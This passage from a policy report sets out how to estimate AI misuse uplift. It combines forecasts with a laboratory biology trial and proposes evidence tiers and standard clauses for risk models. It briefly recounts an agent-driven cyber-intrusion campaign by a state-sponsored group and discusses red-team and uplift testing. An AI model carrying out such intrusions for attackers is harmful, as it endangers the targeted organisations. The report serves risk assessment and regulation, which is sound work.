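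Multiplying the ratios for each step gives the wrong ratio for the whole sequence because the same people tend to succeed at each step. In the extreme case, suppose 10% of people can do every step without AI, 14.2% can do every step with it, and everyone else fails every step. The ratio is then 1.42 both for each step and for the whole sequence.

The trial's observed results show a similar error. The ratios for growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were 1.25, 0.85 and 1.54, which multiply to 1.62. The observed ratio for completing all three was 0.79. To get the right answer by multiplication, the analyst has to calculate each ratio among people who have already passed the other steps in the chain. The success rates that Hong and colleagues report imply these counts:

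| Step | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew the cells | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 |
| Produced the virus, among those who grew the cells | 14 of 53 | 9 of 42 | 1.23 |
| Assembled the DNA, among those who did both | 4 of 14 | 5 of 9 | 0.51 |
| Completed all three | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 |

Multiplying the first three ratios gives 0.79, as it should. Participants could work on the DNA at any time, so the order of the rows is only for the arithmetic. The 0.51 doesn't show that AI made people worse at assembling DNA, because it depends on nine successes and no longer compares randomized groups. AI may have helped some weaker participants get as far as the virus, which would leave the AI group with less able people at the last step.

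Hong and colleagues partly allowed for this overlap when they planned the trial by assuming that people who grew the cells were more likely to produce the virus. They forecast that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence, a ratio of 2.1. If they had treated the success rates from their pilot simulations as independent, they would have expected about 13% and 31%, a ratio of 2.4.

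If a risk model has several steps but the only evidence is a study's ratio for the whole sequence, the analyst should apply that ratio once, to the whole sequence. The study doesn't provide enough information to split the ratio between the steps.

### Combining the forecasts with the trial

Because the forecasts and the main result concern the same quantity, an analyst can combine them instead of choosing one. The usual Bayesian approach starts with a prior, the estimate and range the analyst would have given before seeing the data, and moves it towards the new result. The more precise the result is relative to the prior, the further the estimate moves. Here the forecasts supply the center of the prior.

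1. **Take natural logarithms of the ratios.** On this scale, a doubling and a halving are equally large changes. The forecasts' 2.25 becomes 0.811, and the trial's 0.79 becomes −0.236.
2. **Give each a spread (a standard deviation on the log scale).** The logarithms of the trial's limits, 0.24 and 2.62, are 2.39 apart. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the trial's spread is 2.39 ÷ 3.92, or 0.61. A ratio of two medians has no range of its own, so the forecasts' spread has to be an assumption. A spread of 0.7 means being 95% sure that the ratio lies between about 0.6 and 8.9.
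3. **Weight each by 1 ÷ spread².** The forecasts get a weight of 2.04 and the trial gets 2.69, which is 57% of the total.
4. **Take the weighted average.** This is (2.04 × 0.811 − 2.69 × 0.236) ÷ 4.73, or 0.216. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio of 1.24.
5. **Calculate the new spread.** This is 1 ÷ √4.73, or 0.46. Going 1.96 spreads in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.50 to 3.06.

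The best estimate is now 1.2 successes a year, which doesn't trigger the rule. The trial lowered the chance that the true ratio is above 2 from 57%, under the prior alone, to 15%.

Adding the forecasts to the trial raises the upper limit from 2.62 to 3.06 because they shift the whole interval upwards. The interval is still narrower in relative terms, with an upper limit about six times its lower limit, compared with eleven times for the trial alone.

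Before combining two sources, the analyst should check that they don't flatly contradict each other. On the log scale, the forecasts and the trial are 1.05 apart. The spread of the difference is √(0.7² + 0.61²), or 0.93, so a gap of this size is unremarkable. If the gap were three or four times the spread, one source would probably contain a serious error, and averaging the two would hide it.

The calculation is approximate because the trial had only nine successes. Estimating the trial's spread directly from the counts gives 0.65 instead of 0.61, and a combined ratio of 1.28. This difference is small compared with the effect of the prior, but a formal analysis should use the counts.

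The prior must also predate the trial's result. Parry and colleagues collected their follow-up forecasts from people who had seen that result. Using those forecasts as the prior and then updating on the trial would count the trial twice and produce a misleadingly narrow range.

### Changing the prior and the size of the trial

The next table repeats the calculation with other priors, including the ratios from the superforecasters' and the virologists' own medians.

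| Center of the prior | Spread | Combined ratio | 95% interval | Chance that the ratio is above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, 2.25 | 0.7 | 1.24 | 0.50 to 3.06 | 15% |
| Superforecasters, 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.18 | 0.48 to 2.90 | 13% |
| Virologists, 1.33 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.40 to 2.44 | 6% |
| All forecasters, more confident | 0.35 | 1.74 | 0.96 to 3.15 | 32% |
| All forecasters, less confident | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.31 to 2.79 | 9% |

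None of the five best estimates triggers the rule, but all five upper limits are above 2. Switching from the full group to the superforecasters changes the estimate much less than halving the spread does. The narrower the prior, the less the trial can change it. With a spread of 0.1, the combined ratio would be 2.19, and the trial would have had almost no effect on it.

The spread of the prior needs its own justification, preferably based on how wrong similar forecasts have been. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments, which is a reason to lower the center of the prior as well as widen it. But the forecasts about software exploits were too low, so the same reduction wouldn't suit every forecast about AI.

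A larger trial would make the choice of prior less important. If a trial ten times as large had the same success rates, its spread would fall to 0.19. The original prior would then give a combined ratio of 0.85, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.22, which rules out a doubling. The ratio would rise only to 1.01 with the more confident prior and fall only to 0.81 with the less confident one. With the original prior, a trial of about 380 participants, two and a half times the actual number, would have been enough to bring the upper limit just below 2.

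Those calculations assume that the larger trial would also find a ratio of 0.79. If it instead found that AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the combined ratio would be 2.0, with an interval of about 1.5 to 2.8. A larger trial would therefore make a developer's estimate more precise, but could also raise it.

### Why the sources won't always rank this way

In this example, the computer-based study gives the highest figure, followed by the forecasts and then the laboratory trial. This order should not be treated as a rule, for instance by always discounting computer-based results. Chan and colleagues describe two earlier studies of work on paper that found little uplift. An OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain in accuracy over the internet alone. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in the viability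 of attack plans written with and without AI. The higher figure in the later computer-based study may partly reflect better models.

A trial will understate the uplift for skilled users if its participants use AI badly. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, and AI raises this to 30% for those who use it well but doesn't help the rest. If a quarter of the AI group uses it well, 15% of the group will succeed, which is 1.5 times the rate without AI. Among attackers who all use it well, the success rate would be 3 times the rate without AI.

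It is uncertain how much this affected the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues accept that the trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. However, in the cell-growing task, they found no clear sign that AI helped participants more if they had more previous experience with language models. This test was weak because it relied on self-reported experience, but it is a reason not to assume that a few more days of training would have changed the result.

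The age of the models is probably a bigger concern. The forecasts and the trial both covered mid-2025 systems, so the combined ratio of 1.24 describes those systems. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give better advice, and Hong and colleagues point to newer AI systems built for biology, which make fewer errors when analysing DNA sequences and writing protocols. This evidence suggests that the ratio is higher for current systems, but not how much higher.

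An analyst can add that increase as a separate estimate. Suppose experts judge that a current model multiplies the old ratio by 1.5, with a spread of 0.5 on the log scale (both numbers are invented). The best estimate becomes 1.24 × 1.5, or about 1.9. The new spread is √(0.46² + 0.5²), or 0.68, which gives an interval of about 0.5 to 7.0. The chance that the ratio is above 2 rises from 15% to 46%. The trial is still a useful starting point, but more than half of the uncertainty, measured as the square of the spread, now comes from expert judgment about newer models.

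In the follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters who had seen the trial's result predicted how the AI group would do in a repeat. The median forecaster expected 7% of the group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the success rate without AI stayed at 6.6%, the ratios would be about 1.1 and 1.7, neither of which would trigger the rule. But a quarter of the forecasters expected at least 15% to succeed in 2030, which would make the ratio at least about 2.3.

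## Matching evidence to tiers

A standard can specify which evidence counts for which parameter before anyone has results, to stop analysts from picking whichever figure suits them. Specialists in reactor safety, earthquake hazard and medicine already grade evidence this way.

### Reactors: generic data, plant data and judgment

A reactor risk model contains hundreds of failure rates, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts can take a rate from generic data, which pool the records of many plants, or from the plant's own records. Two engineering societies, ASME and ANS, publish the American standard that governs this choice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses the 2009 edition, with exceptions, in *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*. In outline, the edition's data requirements are:

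| Type of event | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes significantly to the risk | Generic data, with plant data or an adjustment for unusual features | Generic and plant data combined | Generic and plant data combined |
| Contributes little | As above | Generic data | Generic and plant data combined |
| No data of either kind | Data from the most similar equipment, or expert judgment with written reasons | The same | The same |

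An event is generally significant if it contributes to more than 0.5% of the total risk, or if the total would more than double if the event were certain to happen. Category II, the level the NRC expects for most uses, therefore requires the most work on the estimates that most affect the total risk. Expert judgment is acceptable only when data are missing, and the analyst must record the reasons for it.

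Generic and plant data can also conflict. EPRI (2013), the electricity industry's research institute, gives analysts the example of relief valves that opened by mistake five times in about 913,000 hours, roughly 45 times the generic rate. It advises the analyst to find out whether the two sets of valves belong to the same population, and perhaps to choose one source instead of combining them. An analyst who has both the computer-based biology study and the laboratory trial should ask the same question about those two sources.

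The 2022 edition of the reactor standard excludes accidents that people cause on purpose, such as sabotage and terrorism (ANS, 2022), which is an important limit on its use as a model for AI misuse. Unlike pumps, whose failure rates don't change when published, attackers notice what works and do more of it.

### Earthquakes: grading the expert panel

Nobody can run an experiment on a once-in-10,000-years earthquake, so seismologists depend on structured judgment. In the 1990s the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) wrote guidance on how to use it, which the NRC published. Ake, Munson and colleagues (2018), in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies (NUREG-2213)*, give newer instructions. The process has four levels:

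- **Level 1:** a small team reviews the published data and models and estimates the range of defensible views.
- **Level 2:** the team also questions the specialists who produced the data and models.
- **Level 3:** specialists meet in formal workshops to present data and defend rival models, while peer reviewers follow the study from start to finish.
- **Level 4:** several experts or teams each make their own estimate, and a facilitator combines them.

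These levels measure how hard the team looked for competing views, because nobody can check the answer. A higher level can produce a wider range than a lower one if the workshops reveal a disagreement that the small team missed.

Estimating the number of attackers poses a similar problem. In the ransomware study, experts disagreed about how easily newcomers could start carrying out attacks. At Level 3, those experts would have to defend their positions to each other and to the reviewers.

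### Medicine: a starting grade and reasons to lower it

GRADE is a system that medical panels use to rate how certain they are about a treatment's effect. It has four ratings: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- Bias, for instance if many patients dropped out of one group.
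- Inconsistency, when studies disagree without an explanation.
- Indirectness, when the patients, treatment or outcome differ from those in question.
- Imprecision, when the interval is too wide to support a decision.
- Publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished.

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

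Under GRADE, the carefully run Active Site trial might count as low-certainty evidence at best about a 2026 model used by someone with laboratory training. The trial was randomized, so its rating starts at high. It would lose at least one level for imprecision, because its interval runs from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling, and at least one more for indirectness, because it tested novices with 2025 models on a harmless virus. The same trial would deserve a much higher rating as evidence of how often similar novices succeed with only the internet.

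An AI standard can borrow this way of rating evidence for a particular question. It should grade each source by its method and by how closely the source matches the parameter. Like the reactor standard, it should set the strictest requirements for the parameters that most affect the result. Where measurement is impossible, it can grade the expert panel's procedure, as SSHAC does.

### Proposals for grading AI evidence

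Several recent proposals address part of this problem. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), addressed to a leading AI research conference, sorts published safety claims into five types and lists the materials outsiders would need to evaluate each. The claims include findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability and that safeguards are adequate. It finds that reproducibility is worst for the most consequential claims.

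Evidence must be reproducible, but that doesn't make it relevant. A developer could publish every detail of a benchmark run, and the score might still be a poor guide to what a criminal group would achieve.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) starts from the safety case as a whole, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. It applies Assurance 2.0, an existing method for deciding how much confidence such an argument deserves, and treats the type and quality of the evidence as possible sources of doubt.

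Murray and colleagues point out that a safety case needs extremely high confidence in every supporting claim to justify high confidence in its conclusion. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Readers also can't tell from a single overall confidence figure which claim needs better evidence, so a standard for risk models should grade each parameter separately.

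For human trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* organises its guidelines under five principles that a reviewer can use as a rubric. Most of these principles correspond to GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating.

| Principle | Question for the reviewer | Closest GRADE reason |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome measure the ability in question? | Indirectness |
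| Internal validity | Did access to AI cause the difference? | Bias |
| External validity | Do the people, tasks and models match those in the risk model? | Indirectness |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Are the data strong enough to support the conclusion? | Imprecision |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can outsiders check the work? | Publication bias, in part |

The rubric has no counterpart to inconsistency because it is for single trials. None of these proposals appears to match kinds of evidence to kinds of risk-model parameter.

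### A proposed table of parameters and tiers

The following table is this reference's own proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. Each tier includes the requirements of the tier before it unless the table gives a replacement.

| Parameter | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for people using AI | Structured expert judgment, using a cautious upper value | Tests that resemble the step, plus results from some people with the specified skills | An adequate human trial if the parameter is decisive; otherwise tier 2 evidence |
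| Chance of success for an AI agent acting alone | Structured expert judgment, which may draw on benchmark scores, using a cautious upper value | Repeated runs against a realistic target | Repeated runs by independent testers, with active defenders if real targets have them |
| Chance of success without AI | Past cases or structured expert judgment | Incident frequencies, or the control group of an earlier trial | The control group of the trial, with an explanation of any gap from the incident data; tier 2 evidence if the row above calls for no trial |
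| Number of actors and attempts per actor | Structured expert judgment informed by a review of past cases | A panel that includes outside specialists, plus a count of known incidents | Workshops between experts with rival views, continuous peer review and verified incident data |
| Harm per success | Structured expert judgment, using a cautious upper value | Loss records from similar incidents | A separate, independently reviewed estimate for attacks larger than any on record |

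"Adequate" means the trial passes the checks on allocation, control group, model version, outcome and sample size. At tier 3, the researchers should also give independent analysts the data they need to repeat the main analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioral sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original result.

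The invented ransomware panel shows how the first row works. Its average estimate of the chance of success with AI was 37.5%, with a range of about 18% to 64%. A tier 1 model would use 64%, more than three times the 20% baseline. A developer who thinks this is too high can replace it only by collecting better evidence.

Suppose the developer moves to tier 2 and asks 20 groups with the specified skills to use the AI system to attack a realistic network, and seven succeed. The panel's estimate, given its range, is equivalent to about four successes in 11 attempts. Combining it with the test results gives 11 successes in 31 attempts, or 35%, with a 90% range of about 22% to 50%. The best estimate barely changes, but the highest value the developer has to plan for falls from 64% to 50%. If 14 groups had succeeded, the best estimate would have risen to 58%.

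The cautious value for the baseline, the chance of success without AI, depends on the decision. If a limit applies to total harm and the model multiplies the baseline by an uplift, a high baseline is cautious. If the limit applies to the harm that AI adds and the success rate with AI is measured separately, a low baseline is cautious because it makes the estimated added harm larger. A tier 1 analysis should therefore state whether the limit covers total harm or added harm.

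Tier 3 doesn't require a trial for every parameter. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model for smaller firms has ten factors, and requiring a trial for each would make tier 3 impossible to reach. If a success probability for people using AI is not decisive, tier 2 evidence is enough for both it and the matching probability without AI. The tier 3 requirements in the other rows don't include human trials.

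### Using incident data for actors and attempts

Reports of real incidents can provide evidence about how many people attack and how often. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points in each campaign.

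The case shows that capable attackers were willing to hand most of an intrusion to an agent, so a risk model in which they use AI only for advice is out of date. It also gives the number of attempts by one group in one campaign and a rough success rate. Three successes in 30 attempts would be 10%, and six would be 20%.

Anthropic's report does not provide an uplift parameter, because nobody knows how many organisations the same group would have attacked or entered without Claude. Anthropic could see only the campaigns that used its own systems and that it managed to detect. If it detects one such campaign in four, the true number is four times what it reports. Attackers who use a downloadable model may leave no trace with any developer.

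An analyst also has to decide what counts as one observation. EPRI advises counting dependent failures that occur close together as one, because a common cause can make a single problem look like many. The 30 attacks count as 30 attempts when the parameter is attempts per actor, but as only one observation of a group deciding to attack. They also provide less evidence than 30 independent tests would, because copies of one agent share weaknesses.

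Larger collections of incidents can help in choosing scenarios. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that used more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI to identify representative attacks. Experts then identified the bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of the attacker's total resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps. Using incidents to decide where to test demands less of the data than using them to estimate the number of attacks next year.

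A record with no incidents is also evidence. EPRI describes a peer review that criticised analysts for not statistically updating their estimates when a plant had recorded no failures. As few as 200 to 1,000 uses without a failure could have halved some estimates. Similarly, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the baseline.

When the analyst has no other information and no events have occurred in *t* years, EPRI estimates the yearly rate as 0.5 ÷ *t*. Thirty years without a certain kind of attack would give an estimate of about 1.7% a year. A true rate above about 10% a year would be hard to reconcile with that record, because 30 years without an attack would then happen less than 5% of the time.

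The formula works badly when the record is short. One year without an attack after the release of a new AI system would give a rate of 0.5 attacks a year, however unlikely an attack was. EPRI warns of this and recommends starting from what analysts know about similar equipment. If the analyst instead adds that year to the earlier 30, the estimate falls only from 1.67% to 1.61%. A lack of incidents since release is therefore weak evidence that a new system is safe.

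Pooling the 31 years also assumes that the rate stayed the same. If a capable AI system appeared in the last year, the earlier data come from a different situation, and the analyst needs a separate estimate of how much the rate changed.

The NRC's guidance accepts a plant's own operating history when it is "of sufficient quality". For AI incidents, a reviewer could check five things:

1. Someone other than the developer has verified the incident.
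2. The record shows what the AI did, with enough detail to separate real help from incidental use.
3. The analyst has estimated what share of incidents the source could detect.
4. The dates allow a comparison of periods before and after a capable model became available.
5. The same incidents have not already shaped the experts' estimates, since using them again would be double counting.

Incident data can also test a finished model. Murray and colleagues suggest reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but real-world losses show no such change. That check could be possible within a year or two for common cybercrime, but a standard for attacks that happen once in decades has to rely on the quality of the elicitation.

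### Finding the decisive parameter

A parameter's significance in the four-factor formula is better judged by whether its plausible range is wide enough to change the decision. The reactor standard judges significance by how much of the risk involves a given event. That test doesn't work here because the formula multiplies four numbers, so every factor is involved in all of the risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks would cause $4 million of expected harm a year without AI, and that stronger safeguards would cost $5 million a year and remove all the harm AI adds. With the safeguards, the remaining harm and the cost of the safeguards total $9 million a year, so they are worth having if the expected harm without them is higher than that. The table changes one parameter at a time and leaves the others at their best estimates.

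| Parameter | Best estimate | Range | Harm at the low end | Harm at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume uplift | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 | $7.7 million | $8.8 million |
| Efficacy uplift | 1.6 | 1 to 3 | $5.3 million | $15.8 million |
| Ratio of harm per success | 1.1 | 1 to 1.15 | $7.7 million | $8.8 million |

At the best estimates of all three parameters, expected harm is $8.4 million, so the safeguards narrowly fail the test. Only efficacy uplift can reverse this result by itself, and it does so at about 1.7. A trial should therefore have enough participants to distinguish values below 1.7 from values well above it.

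Checking one parameter at a time can miss the combined effect of several. If volume uplift and harm per success were both at the top of their ranges, expected harm would be $9.2 million even with efficacy at its best estimate. The analyst should therefore also vary the parameters together before accepting weaker evidence for any of them.

In a real model, the number of attackers may well have the widest range, as the experts' disagreement in the ransomware study suggests. If so, a trial would do little to narrow the model's risk estimate, and the money would be better spent on incident reporting and a more thorough elicitation.

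### Deciding whether a trial is worth its cost

In the example, suppose the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the efficacy uplift is 1 and a 30% chance that it is 3, for an average of 1.6. The table shows the yearly cost of each choice, which is the harm plus the price of safeguards.

| Choice | If the uplift is 1 | If the uplift is 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $5.3 million | $15.8 million | $8.4 million |
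| Safeguards | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Safeguards only if a perfect trial finds an uplift of 3 | $5.3 million | $9 million | $6.4 million |

A perfect trial would reduce the average cost by about $2.1 million a year, slightly more than the $1.9 million that the Active Site trial cost. A trial that gave the right answer 80% of the time would save only $1.1 million a year. If it also cost $1.9 million, it would pay for itself if the decision lasted two years, but not if it lasted one.

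Now suppose a red-team exercise costs $300,000 and gives the right answer 70% of the time. It saves about $660,000 a year, so it is worth running even for a decision that lasts one year. The trial is better only if the decision lasts about four years, and few AI systems stay current for that long. A trial would be easier to justify if researchers could reuse its control group and tasks with later models.

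Higher stakes don't always make a trial more valuable. If the baseline harm were $40 million and the safeguards still cost $5 million, the safeguards would be worth having even at an efficacy uplift of 1. No trial result could change the decision to install them, so the developer should do so without waiting. Trials are most valuable when the decision is close and a wrong choice would be expensive.

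This calculation counts harm to the public and costs to the developer equally. A developer that considered only its own costs would usually find the trial too expensive, because other people bear most of the harm. If the standard or the regulator lets developers use such a calculation to avoid a trial, it should specify the method.

### Weak trials and strong tests

Ranking sources by method could place a weak trial above strong testing. Suppose one developer runs a ten-person randomized trial in which three of five people succeed with AI and one of five succeeds without it. The risk ratio is 3, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 20. Another developer asks 60 people with the specified skills to use the AI to attack a realistic network, and 24 (40%) succeed, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%. A rule that ranked randomized trials above other tests would put the ten-person trial first,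 although the larger test is much more informative about success with AI.

The proposed tiers avoid this by treating the method as a starting point, as GRADE does. The ten-person trial is too small to be adequate at tier 3, so it counts only as some human performance data at tier 2. The 60-person test also qualifies at tier 2 and would have far more influence on the estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* supports this treatment, warning that even a trial with strong randomization may lack the statistical evidence for its conclusions.

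The 60-person test still lacks a comparison group, and the 20% baseline from real networks can't replace one. The developer could fix this by recruiting more people and randomly assigning who gets the AI, which would make the test a randomized trial. Tier 3 therefore still requires a trial when people do the work and the uplift is decisive.

When an agent carries out the whole attack, testing the agent is more direct than running a human trial. A human trial would mainly measure how well participants delegate, so the table doesn't require one for that parameter. An old trial can also be less relevant than a new test. If an adequate trial used a 2025 model and current agents succeed much more often on the same tasks, the trial's uplift estimate needs adjusting based on the new tests.

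Some of the objection remains, because closeness requires judgment. One reviewer might lower a trial's grade by one level for testing an older model, and another by two. Developers will argue for whichever grade helps them. Reviewers should record each reason for lowering a grade and how much it counted, so that disputes are about specific differences between the study and the risk model, such as the age of the AI system or the skill of the participants.

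## Writing minimum acceptable sources into a standard

No law or standard in force in late 2026 seems to require a particular kind of evidence for an uplift parameter. But several texts mention uplift studies or set general rules for testing, and drafters can borrow from them.

### What existing texts require

The most detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers developers of the most advanced models. In the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute (*Safety & Security Chapter*), developers "will conduct at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Human uplift studies appear only in a list of example methods, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming. Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The chapter gives a rating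 of "moderate" as an example, so a developer could comply without any uplift parameter.

The chapter does set minimums for the quality of testing. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and testers must be at least as good as the relevant attackers at getting results from the model. External validity comes closest to a rule about sources, because a benchmark that resembles no part of an attack would lack it. But developers decide how close the resemblance must be. The chapter also gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, half as long as participants spent in Active Site's laboratory.

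The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations by other means. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

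The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more specific about uplift. When a task doesn't divide neatly into a part for the person and a part for the AI, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) calls testing the two together "the only way to obtain a directly meaningful indicator of performance". The guidelines are voluntary, though, and still a draft. Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, shows no final version after public comments closed in March 2025.

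*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets requirements for reporting, not for evidence. Its 28 criteria are meant to give outsiders enough information to judge a chemical or biological evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that STREAM covers benchmarks and explicitly excludes randomized trials. A developer could therefore meet every STREAM criterion without having direct evidence of uplift. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, lists human uplift studies as one type of evaluation and suggests that they use a "status quo" such as the internet for comparison.

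US state laws also focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, but neither prescribes a method for measuring uplift. SB 53 is already in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Aguirre and colleagues recommend also requiring developers to report the uplift their models provide.

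These texts also use different baselines. NIST tells developers to account for tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 excludes information publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer could report little uplift under NIST's comparison and a lot under SB 53's, so a standard should require developers to fill in a specification sheet before they collect evidence.

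### Accepted sources and substitutes

The clauses below are this report's own proposals, and a committee would have to set and defend the numbers in them. The first clause uses the table of parameters and tiers from the previous section.

> **Accepted sources.** For each parameter, the developer must submit the evidence the tier table requires. Tier 1 evidence is enough if the estimated risk stays below the limit when every parameter is set to its cautious value. Otherwise the developer needs tier 2 evidence, or tier 3 if one successful attack could kill more than 1,000 people or if the public can download the model.

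Setting every parameter to its cautious value overstates the total risk, so a developer whose estimate is still below the limit probably doesn't need better evidence. NIST similarly recommends starting with tests that need few resources and using more precise ones if the results are "inconclusive or indicate a potential risk". Downloadable models need stronger evidence because the developer can't withdraw them if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

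A developer may replace a required trial with an adequate trial that someone else ran, or one on a more capable model. A benchmark may replace a trial only if its tasks are clearly easier than the attack step and the model fails nearly all of them.

A model that can't identify flaws in short pieces of code is unlikely to help much in finding them in real software. Success on short pieces of code would be much weaker evidence that the model can help, because finding flaws in real software could still be too hard for it. NIST accepts evidence from distantly related tasks only "where large error is acceptable".

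People and AI together can sometimes do what the AI can't do alone, as novices may have done on Humanity's Last Exam, so a model's failure on a benchmark isn't conclusive. The clause therefore requires the model to fail nearly all the tasks, not just most.

### Harmless tasks and restricted reports

Participants in an uplift trial might learn to make a weapon, and a published report of the trial might show attackers which steps AI makes easier.

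> **Hazardous information.** Participants must work on a harmless stand-in if the real task would be dangerous or illegal. The regulator must receive the full report. The public version may leave out details that would help an attacker, but it must include the study's design, the number of participants and the main result.

NIST's example of a stand-in is making a safe biological agent with similar properties to a dangerous one. For red-team exercises, it adds that a stand-in should be at least as easy as the real attack, so that a red team's failure at the stand-in is reassuring.

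A success rate from an easier stand-in task can serve as a cautious upper value for the real step, but a risk ratio cannot. If 60% of people complete the stand-in without AI and 90% complete it with AI, the developer can use 90% for the real step. The ratio of 1.5 could be far too low, because the easy task left little room for AI to raise the success rate.

NIST suggests that developers can usually publish their general method, the broad types of attacker they considered and how they chose their experts. It advises more care with detailed scenarios, risk estimates for specific scenarios and information about particular pathogens. Published results may therefore have to describe a broad category, such as "laboratory work by novices". Under the EU Code, developers send their report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, with redactions only where national security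 law requires them, and the public gets a summary.

Some attack steps have no harmless equivalent. For these the developer has to rely on an expert panel, and the standard should accept the panel's cautious value at every tier.

### The bridging argument

> **Bridging argument.** The developer must list every known difference between the study and the parameter's specification, estimate how much each one raises or lowers the result, and give reasons for each estimate. If it cannot estimate the effect of a difference that might change the decision, the default value applies.

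NIST already asks developers to document how their test tasks relate to the misuse risk, including the uncertainties. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says every study should state which people, tasks and AI systems its findings cover, and what further evidence would be needed to apply them more widely. The clause also requires a number, because a developer could otherwise admit that its participants were unlike real attackers and still use their results unchanged.

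Suppose a developer tested computer science students but its risk model is about experienced criminals. The developer might argue that the criminals would succeed 5 to 15 percentage points more often, based on how much experience mattered among the students. A reviewer can challenge that range but would have no way to check a statement that the students were "broadly representative".

### Independent estimates and complete records

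> **Independence.** The pay and job prospects of anyone who estimates a parameter or scores a study must not depend on the result. At tier 2 and above, outside specialists must score the study. At tier 3, an outside team must run the study and be free to publish its findings.

The EU chapter already requires qualified independent evaluators in most cases. NIST recommends that developers choose red teams partly for their independence and lack of conflicting incentives. The developer will usually have to pay the outside team, but they can agree on the fee in advance so that it doesn't depend on the result.

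Few people have experience running uplift trials, so a developer might not find an outside team. The EU chapter accepts this if the developer has searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then consider the extra uncertainty, though the chapter doesn't specify how much uncertainty to add. A more concrete exception would let the developer run the study itself if outside analysts check the raw data and repeat the main analysis.

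> **Registration and disclosure.** The developer must register the study's specification, main outcome and sample size before the first participant starts. Each submission must list every registered study of the parameter, with its results, including studies that ended early.

Without this rule, a developer could run several small trials and submit the most reassuring one. If a developer ran three trials with Active Site's 36% power on a model that doubled the odds of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one showed no significant difference.

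The EU chapter requires developers to give the AI Office "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". That is a strong rule, but a developer could decide that an abandoned trial wasn't relevant, and the AI Office might never learn of it. A register of trials would reveal the omission. To protect commercial secrets, the regulator could keep entries sealed until the developer submits its risk model.

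### When a result expires

Trials take longer than the gaps between model releases. Aguirre and colleagues published their results on 28 May 2026, about eight months after the RAND trial started. If a standard required a separate trial for every model before release, developers would have to wait months or ignore the requirement.

> **Expiry.** A trial result covers another model only if that model scores no higher than the tested one on at least two relevant benchmarks and the tested model scored below 80% on both. The developer must then raise the upper limit of the success rate by at least a quarter.

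One trial of a developer's most capable model could cover its smaller and cheaper ones. If the upper limit for success with the tested model was 40%, the developer would use at least 50% for a weaker model. The developer needs the extra margin because benchmarks test the AI alone, and people might get more help from a model that scores slightly lower but gives clearer answers or refuses less often.

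The EU chapter has a comparable shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The newer model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or small increases that don't materially raise the risk. If the older model later stops qualifying as a safe reference, the developer has up to six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. Under the clause proposed here, the default value would apply immediately.

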